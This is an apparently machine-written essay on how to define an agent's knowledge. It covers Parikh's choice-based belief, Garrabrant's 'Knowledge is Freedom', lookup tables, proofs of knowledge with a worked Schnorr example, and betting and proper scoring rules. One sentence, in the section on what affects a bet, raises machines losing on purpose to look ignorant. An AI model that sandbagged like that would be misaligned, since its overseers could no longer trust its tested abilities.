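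The second kind depends on sentences. A person with a language has a stock of sentences and consults it when a plan depends on a condition. If the plan is "if φ, do one thing; otherwise, do another" and the person takes the first branch, the person believes φ. The person also knows φ if φ is true and, as far as we can judge, the person would take φ to be true in similar circumstances only if it were true. For example, Lois Lane plans to ask Clark Kent about dinner if she sees him. When she sees Superman on her balcony, she doesn't ask, because "I am seeing Clark Kent" is not in her stock of sentences. She does not know that she is seeing Clark Kent, although Superman is Clark Kent.

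Answering a question is one such plan. The agent tries to decide whether φ is true and then takes the branch marked "yes", "no" or "I don't know". A liar does the same but reverses the answer. The answering account is thus a special case of Parikh's, in which any choice between branches can reveal a belief and speech is the most convenient choice to observe.

The condition about similar circumstances rules out luck, much as Dretske's theory does for the host who would have taken any knock for his friend's. But it cannot rule out lucky guesses about theorems if we apply it to one theorem at a time. A student who guesses that a theorem is true could not have believed it when it was false, because it could not have been false. To exclude the student, we have to count guesses about other statements as similar circumstances, and Parikh does not specify how similar they must be. His condition also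 depends on what "we believe" the agent would do, so whoever ascribes the knowledge decides whether the agent meets it.

### Knowledge as freedom to choose

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the foundations of decision-making, proposed a definition of knowledge that doesn't involve sentences. *Knowledge is Freedom* starts with the set of policies an agent could carry out, where a policy assigns an action to every environment the agent might be in. Suppose an agent could carry out two policies, one that presses a red button in every environment and one that presses a green button in every environment. The agent knows whether the sky is blue only if it could also carry out the policy of pressing red if the sky is blue and green if it isn't.

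In general, a fact sorts environments into groups. Let P be the set of policies available to the agent. If we pick one policy from P for each group, the conditional policy follows the one picked for the group containing the actual environment. The agent knows the fact if every such conditional policy is also in P.

If we relabel the buttons "Yes" and "No", knowing whether the sky is blue includes being able to answer the question correctly. The agent need not want to answer, or ever press a button. A commenter on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* described a similar model from economics. In it, a medieval smith who cannot tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same way. A slip of paper with a different symbol for each kind removes this constraint on his choices by letting him treat them differently.

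The definition has some strange consequences, several of which Garrabrant points out. An agent that can only do one thing, such as a brick, knows everything, because its single policy leaves nothing to combine. One commenter fixed this by requiring that the agent be able to demonstrate its knowledge, which means P must also contain policies that act differently when the fact is different. A brick has no such policies. An agent can also lose knowledge by gaining options. Suppose an agent has time to work out either whether a number is even or whether it is large, but not both. It can do everything that an agent that knows only the first fact can do, and more. Yet some combinations of its policies would require both facts, so by the definition it does not fully know either.

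An agent with at least two actions to choose from also cannot know its own action. If it did, it could carry out the policy "do B if I am doing A, and do A otherwise", which contradicts itself. Garrabrant welcomed this result because it fits the intuition that someone who already knows what they will do has decided. The result is harder to accept as a claim about knowledge in general, because a person walking to the station would say so without hesitation if asked, and on the answering account they therefore know it.

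Theorems cause trouble here as well. A theorem puts all environments in the same group, so a conditional policy based on it is just one of the original policies, and every agent counts as knowing every theorem. Another commenter suggested sorting the agent's models of the world instead of the ways the world could be, since a model can leave open a question that mathematics settles. Someone who replied agreed that the environments should represent the agent's subjective beliefs. That may well be the right fix, but it assumes an account of belief, whereas asking the agent whether the theorem is true does not.

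### What nobody ever asks

Under the answering account, the crew of Flint's sunken ship can have knowledge even though nobody ever used their map. But their knowledge then depends on how they would have answered questions that nobody asked, and we need some reason to believe they would have given those answers.

Parikh discusses what people know when they are not in the middle of any relevant plan. For example, we know that the earth goes round the sun even while brushing our teeth. We have given that answer before and expect to give it again, so we assume we would also give it in between. He calls this a continuity assumption, and it is usually correct.

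Perhaps nobody ever asked the ship's navigator about the headland, so there may be no earlier and later answers to connect. But her drawing of the map can serve in place of an answer. To draw the headland north of the reef, she had to take one branch of her plan rather than another, and if the headland had been elsewhere, she would have drawn it elsewhere. She therefore satisfied Parikh's definition as she drew, and by the continuity assumption she still knew where the headland was when the ship went down.

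One of Flint's commenters argued that either the ship and the go-kart with the data recorder both have knowledge or neither does, since we could find an accurate map on the ship and accurate recordings in the kart. On the answering account the two cases differ. If we ask the crew where the headland is, they can look at the map and tell us, but the kart doesn't respond if we ask it which way the track bends. Someone with a computer could work out the answer from the recordings, and the person, the computer and the recordings together would then be a system that can answer. The same commenter noted that this would take much more computation than reading a map.

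The crew's glance at the chart raises a problem for "would answer if asked". Parikh says that when someone asks whether we know the time, we usually look at our watches. A woman with a watch in her pocket would give the right time if asked, but it seems wrong to say that she knew it before she looked. We could rule out answers that depend on a new observation, but that could also rule out the navigator's answers, since she may need to look at her chart. Whether we say she knows depends on whether we are asking the navigator alone or the navigator together with her chart. Similarly, if we count the watch as part of the system, the woman and her watch together do know the time.

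Halpern and Pucella face the same choice with a robot that measures its distance from a wall. They can treat the sensor reading as part of the robot's local state, or let the knowledge algorithm take a reading when the robot is asked a question. With the second option, the theory leaves it to the person who builds the model to make sure that the algorithm uses only what the sensor can detect and does not take the true distance from the model.

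Ruling out new thinking would be harder still. Aaronson gives the example of two composite numbers. Most people have come across the fact that 91 is composite, but may need a moment to recall it. Hardly anyone has ever considered 83,190, yet anyone who is asked can see at once that it is composite. If knowledge had to be in place before the question, we would know the fact that takes us longer to produce and not the one that we can state immediately. So an answering account should allow some computation after the question, and it then has to say how much. (The wording of the question can matter too, since some phrasings make the computation much easier.)

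### The giant lookup table

If answers are all that matter, a machine could in principle produce them without any thinking. Aaronson supposes that two people never need to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one of them is satisfied that the other is conscious. They could then have only finitely many conversations. A table could list every possible conversation up to each point, along with what a particular person would say next. A machine that only looked up its replies in this table would be indistinguishable from that person in conversation. If the table were filled with correct answers instead, then on the answering account the machine would know everything anybody could ask it. For mathematical questions, looking up the answers would even be a sound knowledge algorithm.

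Many people feel that such a table understands nothing. Aaronson credits Ned Block, Ian Parberry, Hector Levesque, Stuart Shieber and others with the reply that the table would be too large to exist. Even a table of the products of all pairs of fifty-digit numbers would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. The method that children learn at school fits on a page and needs about 2,500 single-digit multiplications to multiply two such numbers. A machine of realistic size that multiplies fifty-digit numbers correctly must therefore be using some method. By the same reasoning, a compact program that could answer questions on any subject would need concepts and some capacity to learn and reason.

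The reply is to add a limit on size and time to the account of knowledge as what a system answers. Aaronson points out that when we ask whether someone knows Spanish or the rules of bridge, we are asking whether they have an internal method for answering a large range of questions, and he suggests adding "in a reasonable amount of time". He is reluctant to say that the same limit separates conscious machines from unconscious ones, but it is easier to accept as a condition on knowledge because that is a weaker claim.

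A drawback of the efficiency limit is that two machines that would give the same answers to every question, one using a method and the other an enormous table, differ in what they know. The physicist Roger Penrose had objected that a machine might just as well hold a list of false theorems, and asked how we are to decide which machine to trust. Aaronson complained that this response replaces tests of what a machine can do with "murkier internal criteria". The efficiency limit also concerns what is inside the machine, but applying it only requires measuring and timing the machine, not judging whether it understands.

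Looking things up cannot be what is wrong with the table either. Most adults know that seven eights are fifty-six because they memorised it, and nobody thinks they know it less well than a person who adds up seven eights each time. The limit also excludes nothing when there is only one question. For example, nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but one of two tiny programs, "print Yes" and "print No", answers it correctly in an instant. Parikh makes a similar point against appeals to computational difficulty. If the conjecture is true, some sound system of logic has it as an axiom, and its proof there is one line long. The limit therefore works only for large families of questions, and the answering account is more defensible when applied to knowing how to multiply than to knowing a single product.

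Whether a table counts as knowledge may also depend on where its entries came from. Suppose someone fills in a table of the depths of fifty harbours at random and happens to get them all right. The table is compact and quick to use, so the efficiency limit doesn't exclude it. Parikh's condition does, because if one of the harbours had been shallower, the table would still have given the same figure, whereas a surveyor's table would have given the shallower depth. But the two tables contain the same fifty numbers, so an examiner who could only ask for depths couldn't tell them apart.

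## Knowledge as what questioning can extract: the definition used in cryptography

The answering account assumes that a system will state what it knows when asked. Someone logging in to a remote computer wants to show that she knows her secret key without sending it, because an eavesdropper could intercept the key and use it. Cryptographers therefore needed a definition of knowing a secret that doesn't depend on anyone stating it.

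### A secret that nobody states

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff faced this problem in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). In an interactive proof, a machine called the prover tries to convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true by answering questions that depend partly on chance. The researchers wanted proofs that would convince the verifier of the claim and give it no other knowledge.

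In one of their proofs, the verifier asks the prover which numbers are perfect squares in a kind of arithmetic where this is hard to tell. An honest verifier constructs the numbers itself, so it already has the answers. A dishonest one could send a number such as 42 without knowing whether it is a square, and would learn something from the reply. The prover therefore replies only after the verifier has shown that it already knows the answer. Proving that this safeguard works requires a definition of "already knows".

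Suppose a machine picks two large primes, multiplies them, erases them and prints the product. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed informally that the machine knew the factors if an efficient procedure could use the machine to compute them. The procedure may run the machine several times and alter its memory between runs. They thought it too narrow to require that the factors were written in the machine's memory at some point, or that someone watching its internal states could quickly work them out. A machine might be able to compute the factors efficiently but never do so, and an observer might be unable to work them out from its internal states.

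Knowledge in this sense differs from information. If one machine sends another a thousand random bits, it sends a thousand bits of information but no knowledge, because the receiver could have generated random bits itself. The factors of a published number add no information, because the number already determines them, but they are knowledge to anyone who cannot compute them.

### Schnorr's protocol in small numbers

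The cryptographer Claus Schnorr devised a protocol for proving knowledge of a secret exponent, which *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, gives as a simple example. We can follow it in arithmetic modulo 23, where only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The successive powers of 2 are then

2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1,

after which they repeat. Because the cycle has eleven steps, exponents count only modulo 11. The prover's secret is x = 7, and it publishes y = 2⁷ = 13. Anyone can find 7 by running along this list, but for suitably chosen primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a fast way to get from y back to x on an ordinary computer.

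One round of the protocol goes as follows:

- The prover picks a random number r, say 3, and sends the commitment t = 2³ = 8.
- The verifier picks a random challenge c from 0 to 10, say 2.
- The prover sends the response s = r + cx = 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11.
- The verifier checks that 2ˢ = t × yᶜ. Here 2⁶ = 18, and 8 × 13² is also 18.

Now suppose an examiner can rewind the prover, that is, return it to the moment just after it sent the 8, with r still equal to 3. This time the examiner sends the challenge 5, and the prover responds with 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11. The examiner now has two equations, 6 = r + 2x and 5 = r + 5x. Subtracting one from the other removes r:

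x = (6 − 5) / (2 − 5) = 1 / (−3) modulo 11

Since −3 is the same as 8 modulo 11, and 8 × 7 = 56 leaves remainder 1, the answer is x = 7.

The verifier's checks are enough to make this work, even if the prover didn't follow the rules. Any machine that passes both checks has produced numbers for which 2⁶ = 8 × 13² and 2⁵ = 8 × 13⁵. Dividing the first equation by the second gives 2 = 13⁻³, which determines x, the secret exponent to which 2 must be raised to give 13. Being able to answer both challenges therefore amounts to having x, because a few lines of arithmetic recover it from the two responses, however the machine found them.

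Being able to answer only one is no evidence of having it. A cheat who guesses that the challenge will be 2 can choose the response 6 first and work backwards to the commitment, 2⁶ / 13² = 8. If the guess is right, the conversation runs 8, 2, 6, exactly as it did with the honest prover. A recording of it therefore proves nothing, and an honest verifier gains nothing from it that it could not have written down itself. But the cheat is stuck if the challenge is anything other than 2, so it passes one round with probability 1/11 and three rounds with probability 1/1,331. (As with Rabin's test for primes, this is the chance that a cheat passes, not the chance that someone who has passed is a cheat.)

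### The definition

*On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) turned this idea into a general definition. A test proves knowledge of a secret if any machine that passes it more often than luck would allow can be used to compute the secret. The procedure that computes the secret is called the knowledge extractor. In the example, the extractor is the examiner who rewinds the prover and does the subtraction.

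To state this exactly, let z be a public problem and call any solution to it a witness. In the example, z consists of 23, 2 and 13, and the witness is 7. Let a(z) be the probability that a given prover gets the verifier to accept. The knowledge error, κ(z), is roughly the probability that the verifier might accept a prover that does not know a witness. The verifier's test is a proof of knowledge with error κ if it meets two conditions:

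- Some prover can pass the test every time, for every z that has a witness.
- There are a single extractor and a constant d that work for all provers and all z that have a witness. Whenever a(z) > κ(z), the extractor outputs a witness, and the average number of steps it takes is at most

|z|ᵈ / (a(z) − κ(z)),

where |z| is the length of the problem when written out. The extractor receives z and can ask for the prover's next message at any point in any conversation, which counts as one step however long the prover takes. It does not receive the prover's memory or the random numbers the prover used.

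In the Schnorr example, κ is 1/11. The fraction is 1.1 times |z|ᵈ for a prover that always passes, about 2.4 times |z|ᵈ for one that passes half the time, and 110 times |z|ᵈ for one that passes 10% of the time. At a pass rate of 1/11 or less, the definition requires nothing, because a prover could do that well by guessing.

Earlier definitions did not tie the time allowed for extraction to the prover's chance of passing. Feige, Fiat and Shamir, in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, used proofs of knowledge for identification, and their definition required extraction only from provers with a substantial chance of passing. Bellare and Goldreich accepted that this was enough for identification, but not for a service that decrypts a message only for callers who have shown that they already know its contents. A caller who rarely passes still receives a decryption each time they do. To show that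 the service gives nothing away, we need an extractor that could have supplied the contents instead. With a knowledge error of zero, extraction from a caller who passes one time in a thousand may take a thousand times as long, but it is needed only one time in a thousand, so the average time does not increase.

The knowledge error also lets us say what a single round proves. In Bellare and Goldreich's example, two networks are identical except for the labels on their points, and the secret is the relabelling that turns one into the other. The prover sends a freshly relabelled copy, and the verifier picks one of the two originals at random and asks how the copy matches it. The two possible answers together would reveal the secret, but a cheat can prepare one of them and pass half the time, so the error is 1/2. Repeating the round reduces the error, as it does in Schnorr's protocol.

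Cryptographers have since proposed stricter versions of the definition. Goldreich, in *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, replaced the limit on the extractor's average running time with a strict limit. Halevi and Micali (1998), in *More on Proofs of Knowledge*, objected that cryptographers had paid little attention to the prover in earlier definitions, and required the prover's time on the proof to be comparable to the time it would spend in an extraction. Bellare and Goldreich deliberately set no limit on the prover, and argued that it makes sense to talk about what a machine with unlimited computing power knows. But the basic definition has lasted, and *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) still uses a version with a knowledge error and a limit on the extractor's expected steps.

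### Performance instead of testimony

The prover never has to report its knowledge sincerely, which removes a weakness of the answering account. It could add "I have no idea what x is" to every response, and the extractor would still recover 7. The prover also doesn't need to have x written anywhere inside it. A machine that looks up its responses in a giant table counts as knowing x too. This is harder to dispute than it is for a lookup table that holds conversations, because x can be computed from two suitable entries in the table.

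However, a machine with 7 in its memory that refuses to take part never passes, so it does not count as knowing anything under this definition. Bellare and Goldreich explicitly define the knowledge that an interaction demonstrates, not everything the prover knows. A machine can therefore fail the test despite having the knowledge, although passing is good evidence that it has it. Goldwasser and colleagues' informal definition covers more cases, because their procedure can see the machine's random choices and alter its memory. It could rerun the machine that erased its primes, with the same random choices, and stop it before the erasure. This helps with a machine that has a reason to conceal what it knows, but only if the examiner has access to its internals.

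Even the narrower definition depends on rewinding the prover, which ordinary questioners cannot do. A verifier can ask a second question, but the prover will have picked a new r by then. If the verifier could rewind the prover and pose a different challenge with the same r, it could steal the secret. We cannot rewind people either, so we cannot directly test whether a person would have answered the other challenge too. For a program, an examiner who can save and restore its state can run that test. In the answering account, similar claims about questions that nobody asked had to rest on continuity.

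### Secrets that anyone can check

The definition is most useful when a solution is hard to find and easy to check. If it is easy to find, the extractor can find it alone and ignore the prover. Even a test that accepts everyone then meets the definition, and a prover that knows nothing would count as having proved its knowledge. The toy example has this defect, since anyone can try all eleven exponents. So does any question with only a few possible answers that we can quickly check. If an object is in one of eight places and the extractor can look in each, it doesn't need to question a system that knows where the object is. Aaronson's waterfall test has the same difficulty, which is why the decoder had to be too weak to answer alone.

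The definition applies only when the verifier can check the answer. Suppose a navigator knows where a headland lies, but her examiner has no chart and cannot visit the coast. The navigator may convince the examiner that she is sincere, but there is no calculation like 2⁶ = 8 × 13² (mod 23) that her answer must satisfy. Most everyday knowledge falls outside the definition, either because the question has few possible answers or because the examiner cannot check the answer independently.

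The definition fits mathematics better, because the witness can be a written proof of limited length. The program "print Yes" would then fail a test of whether it knows Goldbach's conjecture, even if the conjecture is true, because an extractor could get a proof from it only if the extractor could find one without help. But a student who learned from a reliable textbook that a theorem is true would also fail. The definition requires knowing a proof, which is more than most people mean when they say someone knows a theorem.

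The definition also has no place for confidence. The quantity a(z) is only a rate of success, though it resembles a degree of belief. A prover that is sure of x and chooses to cooperate half the time has the same a(z) as one that suffers a fault in half of its runs, and the extractor gets x from both. A forecaster who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain has no witness to extract. The definition can also miss partial knowledge of a secret, because knowing that x is odd is not enough to answer the challenges reliably. Someone who guessed 7 by luck counts as knowing it, though they can confirm the guess, like the eavesdropper who guesses a key.

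### Zero knowledge and the logic of knowledge

The standard logic of knowledge cannot describe these secrets, because by its definition the verifier implicitly knows x as soon as it has y. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff note in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), the journal version of their paper, that agents in this logic gain knowledge by witnessing an event or being told about it, whereas agents in their own theory gain it by computing on something already public.

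*Knowledge and Security* (2013) contrasts two ideas of secrecy. In the logical approach, a secret is safe if an outsider's observations are compatible with enough different possibilities. In the cryptographic approach, a proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have generated the conversation on its own, given that the claim is true. Goldwasser and colleagues compared the verifier to a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. The reporter has no reason to call if he can produce the same conversations at his typewriter, with the same probabilities.

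Several logicians have tried to combine the two approaches. Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge (Preliminary Report)*, defined interactive proofs using a notion they called practical knowledge, but did not find a formula that is true exactly when a proof is zero-knowledge. Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009), in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*, supplied such a formula and showed that a variant of it characterises proofs of knowledge. So a logic of knowledge can express the cryptographers' idea, but this does not make everyday facts easier to check.

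Other work concerns what the verifier knows afterwards. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2014) starts from the view that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it, and uses zero-knowledge protocols to argue that someone can know a statement without possessing its proof. The textbook student is in a similar position. *A Logic of Interactive Proofs (Formal Theory of Knowledge Transfer)* (2012) distinguishes knowing a proof from knowing that its conclusion is true. An extractor tests for knowledge of a proof, whereas asking when a system knows a fact is about knowledge that something is true. The two are close in Schnorr's protocol, because anyone who has 7 can quickly verify that 2⁷ = 13.

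Researchers have also tried to extend the definition to secrets that are not strings of symbols. *QMA-hardness of Consistency of Local Density Matrices with Applications to Quantum Zero-Knowledge* (2019) defines a proof of quantum knowledge, in which the witness is a quantum state. Extraction is harder here because a measurement can disturb the state, so the extractor cannot simply try again. *A classical proof of quantum knowledge for multi-prover interactive proof systems* (2025) extends the idea to several provers. Despite these large technical changes, the extractor still has a definite witness to recover.

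*A logic of interactive proofs* (2021) uses probability more directly, adding an operator that means "it is almost certain that". In this logic, a protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier is very unlikely to know the prover's secret after the conversation. The operator describes how likely an outcome of the protocol is, not how confident the prover or the verifier is.

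## Knowledge as what an agent would bet on

An extractor has nothing to recover from a weather forecaster, but the forecaster would still pay something for a ticket worth $10 if it rains. The highest price she would pay measures her confidence. This method works for any claim that somebody can settle afterwards, and it relies on her choices rather than on how she describes her own state of mind.

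### Prices and beliefs

*Varieties of Belief and Probability*, by the logician Jan van Eijck, begins with Christiaan Huygens, whose 1657 treatise was the first on probability theory. Suppose someone hides 3 shillings in one hand and 7 in the other and lets a player choose a hand. Huygens valued this offer at 5 shillings, because a player with 5 shillings can get the same prospects from a fair game in which two players stake 5 shillings each and the winner keeps 7 and gives the loser 3.

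Everyone agrees on the chances in that game, so Huygens could work from the chances to the price. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked in the other direction, starting from what a person would choose and working out the chances as that person sees them. He proposed measuring a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. He didn't think strength of feeling could measure it, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted. In his view, we bet all the time. Someone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run, and would stay at home if they thought it unlikely enough.

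The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, working independently, defined probability as a price in *La prévision* (1937). A person's probability for an event is the number p at which they would exchange a sum S, paid only if the event happens, for the certain sum pS. Someone whose p for rain is 0.7 would buy or sell at $7 a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. S may be negative, so the person has to name p without knowing whether they will be buying or selling. If they name a low price in the hope of a bargain, they may have to sell a ticket for less than they think it is worth.

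In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage compared events directly, by which one a person would rather bet on. If a person would rather win $10 on rain than on a coin landing heads, rain is more probable than heads for that person. In Parikh's summary, Savage assumes that an agent's actual and potential choices satisfy certain axioms, and derives from those choices the agent's probabilities and the value the agent puts on each outcome.

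### From odds to a probability

When duck_master, commenting on Flint's post, offered to bet on 1 + 1 = 2 at perhaps 40 to 1, the odds were in favour of the claim. The bettor risks $40 to win $1. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the bet breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

p × 1 = (1 − p) × 40, so p = 40/41 ≈ 0.976.

A bet that risks a to win b has an implied probability of a/(a + b). If the agent cares only about expected winnings, accepting the bet shows only that its credence is at least this high. To find the credence itself, we raise a relative to b until the agent is only just willing to accept.

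duck_master gave two reasons for stopping at 0.976 for something so obvious. One was that a brain's mental arithmetic might be "having a bad day". The other was Cromwell's law, a warning against giving any claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Someone who starts at 0 or 1 and updates by the usual rules of probability can never move away from that value, whatever the evidence. A bettor with a credence of 1 should also be willing to risk everything they own to win a penny. Lindley made an exception for logical truths, which might seem to cover 1 + 1 = 2, but anyone who sometimes makes mistakes in arithmetic has a reason not to rely on that exception.

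We can now state the betting account exactly. An agent knows that φ if and only if:

- φ is true; and
- the agent would accept a bet on φ with an implied probability of at least t, where t is a threshold close to 1.

duck_master would not give any answer on the Riemann hypothesis an implied probability above 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. A threshold between 19 to 1 and 40 to 1 would therefore fit both of duck_master's examples, though they don't require it.

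The bet also needs a judge. In duck_master's version, the judge is all-knowing and settles the bet at once, which avoids two problems. If a human referee settled it, the bettor would be betting on the referee's verdict, so someone who is sure of a theorem but doubts the referee might refuse. If the bet took ten years to settle, the bettor would have to consider what else they could do with the money.

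This definition does not rule out luck. The thirsty travellers who saw a mirage would have bet at long odds that there was water ahead, and there was. They meet both conditions, so a defender would need to add something like Parikh's requirement that the agent would not have accepted the claim in similar circumstances if it had been false.

### Carol's tickets

Nothing so far guarantees that the prices an agent accepts will behave like probabilities. Parikh gives the example of Carol, who assigns a probability of 0.3 to event X, 0.3 to event Y and 0.8 to at least one of them happening. Her prices for tickets that pay $10 are therefore $3, $3 and $8.

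A bookmaker sells Carol a ticket on "X or Y" for $8, and buys a ticket on X and a ticket on Y from her for $3 each. She has paid $8 and received $6, so she is down $2 before the bets are settled.

| What happens | Carol collects | Carol pays out | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither X nor Y | $0 | $0 | −$2 |
| Exactly one of them | $10 | $10 | −$2 |
| Both | $10 | $20 | −$12 |

Carol loses at least $2 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side is called a Dutch book. Carol is vulnerable to one because she gives "X or Y" a probability above 0.6, the sum of her probabilities for X and Y, which the rules of probability don't allow. An agent whose prices follow those rules is safe from Dutch books. By that agent's own probabilities, every ticket at its price has an expected gain of zero, so any collection of tickets does too, whereas a collection that lost money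 in every outcome would have a negative expected gain.

Ramsey and de Finetti used this argument to show that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. Parikh is more interested in the fact that Carol can have her credences at all. If choices reveal beliefs, nothing prevents her from accepting all three bets, whereas if beliefs were sets of possible worlds, nobody could have beliefs that made no sense. Parikh calls Carol's beliefs incoherent, meaning that they are unwise but possible.

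People can make similarly inconsistent choices without a bookmaker. Parikh imagines advising a friend to take an umbrella and then leaving his own at home. If it rains, he gets wet, and if it doesn't, his friend is annoyed at having carried an umbrella for nothing. He loses either way because he advised his friend as if it would rain but acted himself as if it would stay dry. Parikh thinks that people who learn to avoid such losses will learn some logic in the process.

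For agents like Carol, though, the implied probability depends on how the bet is split into tickets. A ticket on X and a ticket on Y together pay at least as much as a ticket on "X or Y", yet she values the pair at $6 and the single ticket at $8. If she valued the single ticket at $9.90 and still valued the pair at $6, she might count as knowing that X or Y would happen when offered the single ticket but not when offered the pair.

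Savage's theory avoids this by assuming that an agent's choices satisfy his axioms. Parikh points out that such agents are not very common, and keeps the rough framework without what he calls its "inappropriate precision". In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey himself replaced the psychological reading of his theory with one on which probability is a consistency condition. On this reading, the laws of probability are conditions that Carol's choices would have to meet if she acted to maximise expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), not descriptions of what goes on in her mind.

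### Bets without language

A bet need not involve money or words. Parikh's digging dog stakes its effort on there being a bone, and it has beliefs in his choice-based sense. He also quotes Ramsey's example of a chicken that stops eating a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. In Ramsey's sense, the chicken believes that the caterpillars are poisonous, though Parikh would say only that it believes eating them has bad consequences.

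Describing the belief behind an agent's choice takes some care. Parikh reports that chickens given a choice between water and mercury tend to prefer the mercury, presumably because it looks more like water than water does. He would conclude only that they believe a thirsty chicken should go for a shiny liquid, not that they believe mercury is good to drink. An observer must also know what the agent wants. Taking an umbrella is a sign that someone believes it is raining only if that person would rather stay dry.

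Beliefs of this kind can also conflict between plans. Someone might drive a colleague to the airport for a two-week holiday and then schedule a meeting for three days later that cannot go ahead without the colleague. The two plans depend on opposite assumptions about whether the colleague will be away.

Parikh's definition has no degrees, which matters for the betting account because that account requires long odds. If a bone is worth five times as much to the dog as the effort of digging, digging is worthwhile whenever the probability of a bone is above 1/5, so a dog that digs may still have considerable doubt. A mountain goat that jumps a ravine for a mouthful of grass risks a great deal for very little, so its jump is better evidence of a high credence that the ledge will hold.

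### Paying people to report what they believe

Finding the longest odds someone will accept can take many offers. It would be quicker to ask them for a probability and pay them using a proper scoring rule, a payment scheme under which they expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe.

The quadratic rule is the simplest to check. The forecaster states a probability q and then pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. If the forecaster's real credence is p, the expected penalty is

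p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying this out gives

p − 2pq + pq² + q² − pq² = p − 2pq + q²,

which we can rewrite as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster has no control over the second term. The first is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. The forecaster therefore minimizes the expected penalty only by stating their true credence. For someone who is 70% confident of rain, the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 0.7, 0.25 for saying 0.5 and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

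Squaring the error is essential here. If the penalty were simply the size of the error, which is 1 − q if it rains and q if it doesn't, the rule would reward exaggeration. The same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for honestly reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain that it will rain.

The quadratic rule is least useful near certainty, where it matters most for an account of knowledge. Someone who rounds a credence of 40/41 up to 1 increases their expected penalty by only (1/41)², or about 0.0006. If the largest possible penalty is $100, that is about 6 cents, and few people would work out their credence more carefully to save that much. The surprise measure −log₂ q that Xu and colleagues used for usable information is also a proper scoring rule, and it is much stricter near certainty. Someone who claims certainty and is wrong receives an infinite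 penalty, which gives people a reason to follow Cromwell's law.

### What else affects a bet

All of these methods assume that the agent is trying to maximize expected money or points, but real bets depend on other things too. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, notes that someone who refuses to bet on religious grounds still has credences, perhaps including a high credence that people who bet go to hell. Other people accept bad odds because they enjoy gambling. Someone may even lose on purpose to look ignorant, as Flint worried machines might.

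Losing money usually hurts more than winning the same amount helps. Suppose a woman with savings of $1,000 is 99% sure of a claim, and each doubling of her savings would be worth the same to her. She would risk $40 to win $1 but refuse to risk $960 to win $24, although the odds are the same and she would gain about $14 on average. Her confidence is the same in both cases, so a betting account of knowledge that doesn't specify how much money is at stake implies that she both knows the claim and doesn't know it.

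Savage's kind of comparison solves this problem. We can ask whether the woman would rather win $10 if the claim is true, or $10 if a ball drawn from a bag with 40 white balls and 1 black one is white. The prize is the same in both cases, so her attitude to risk makes no difference. If she prefers the bet on the claim, her credence in it is above 40/41.

Even this comparison fails if the prize is worth more to her when the claim is true. Let a dollar be worth k times as much to someone if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. For a ticket that pays $1, she breaks even at a price q for which

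p × k × (1 − q) = (1 − p) × q, so q = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

Suppose an employee is 90% sure that her firm will collapse, and money would be worth five times as much to her if it did. Her implied probability is then q = 4.5/4.6 ≈ 0.978, so she would accept odds of 40 to 1. If the firm does collapse, the betting account implies that she knew it would, even though she gave it a 10% chance of surviving. The account can also wrongly deny knowledge. Someone who is 99% sure of a claim, and to whom money would be worth only a fifth as much if it were true, has an implied probability of about 0.952 and would refuse 40 to 1.

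Ramsey knew that money was a poor unit and showed how to replace it with the person's own values. He started with a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as how a coin will land. Suppose she prefers a day at the seaside to a day at home, but doesn't mind whether heads brings the seaside and tails brings home or the other way round. Her credence in heads must then be ½. We can then find an outcome she values exactly as much as an even chance of the seaside or home, and place it halfway between them. Repeating this produces a scale of values.

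The scale then measures her credence in any other claim. If she is indifferent between an outcome worth m for certain and a gamble that gives her a if the claim is true and b if it is false, her credence in the claim is

(m − b) / (a − b).

With a = 10, b = 0 and m = 7, the probability is 0.7. The values a and b are for whole outcomes, including whether the claim is true. This handles the case of the employee whose money matters more if her firm collapses, but it requires many consistent choices, most of which nobody will ever offer her.

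Whatever units we choose, proposing a bet may change the opinion we want to measure. Ramsey compared this to the way introducing a charge to measure an electric field can disturb the field. Suppose a navigator is 99% sure that a headland lies north of a reef. A stranger offers to bet heavily against her, and she thinks a stranger would be ten times as likely to make this offer if she were wrong. Her odds drop from 99 to 1 to 9.9 to 1, a credence of about 0.91, so she refuses to bet at 40 to 1. If knowledge requires accepting a bet at those odds, her refusal implies that she did not know where the headland was, although she would have met the same threshold just before the offer.

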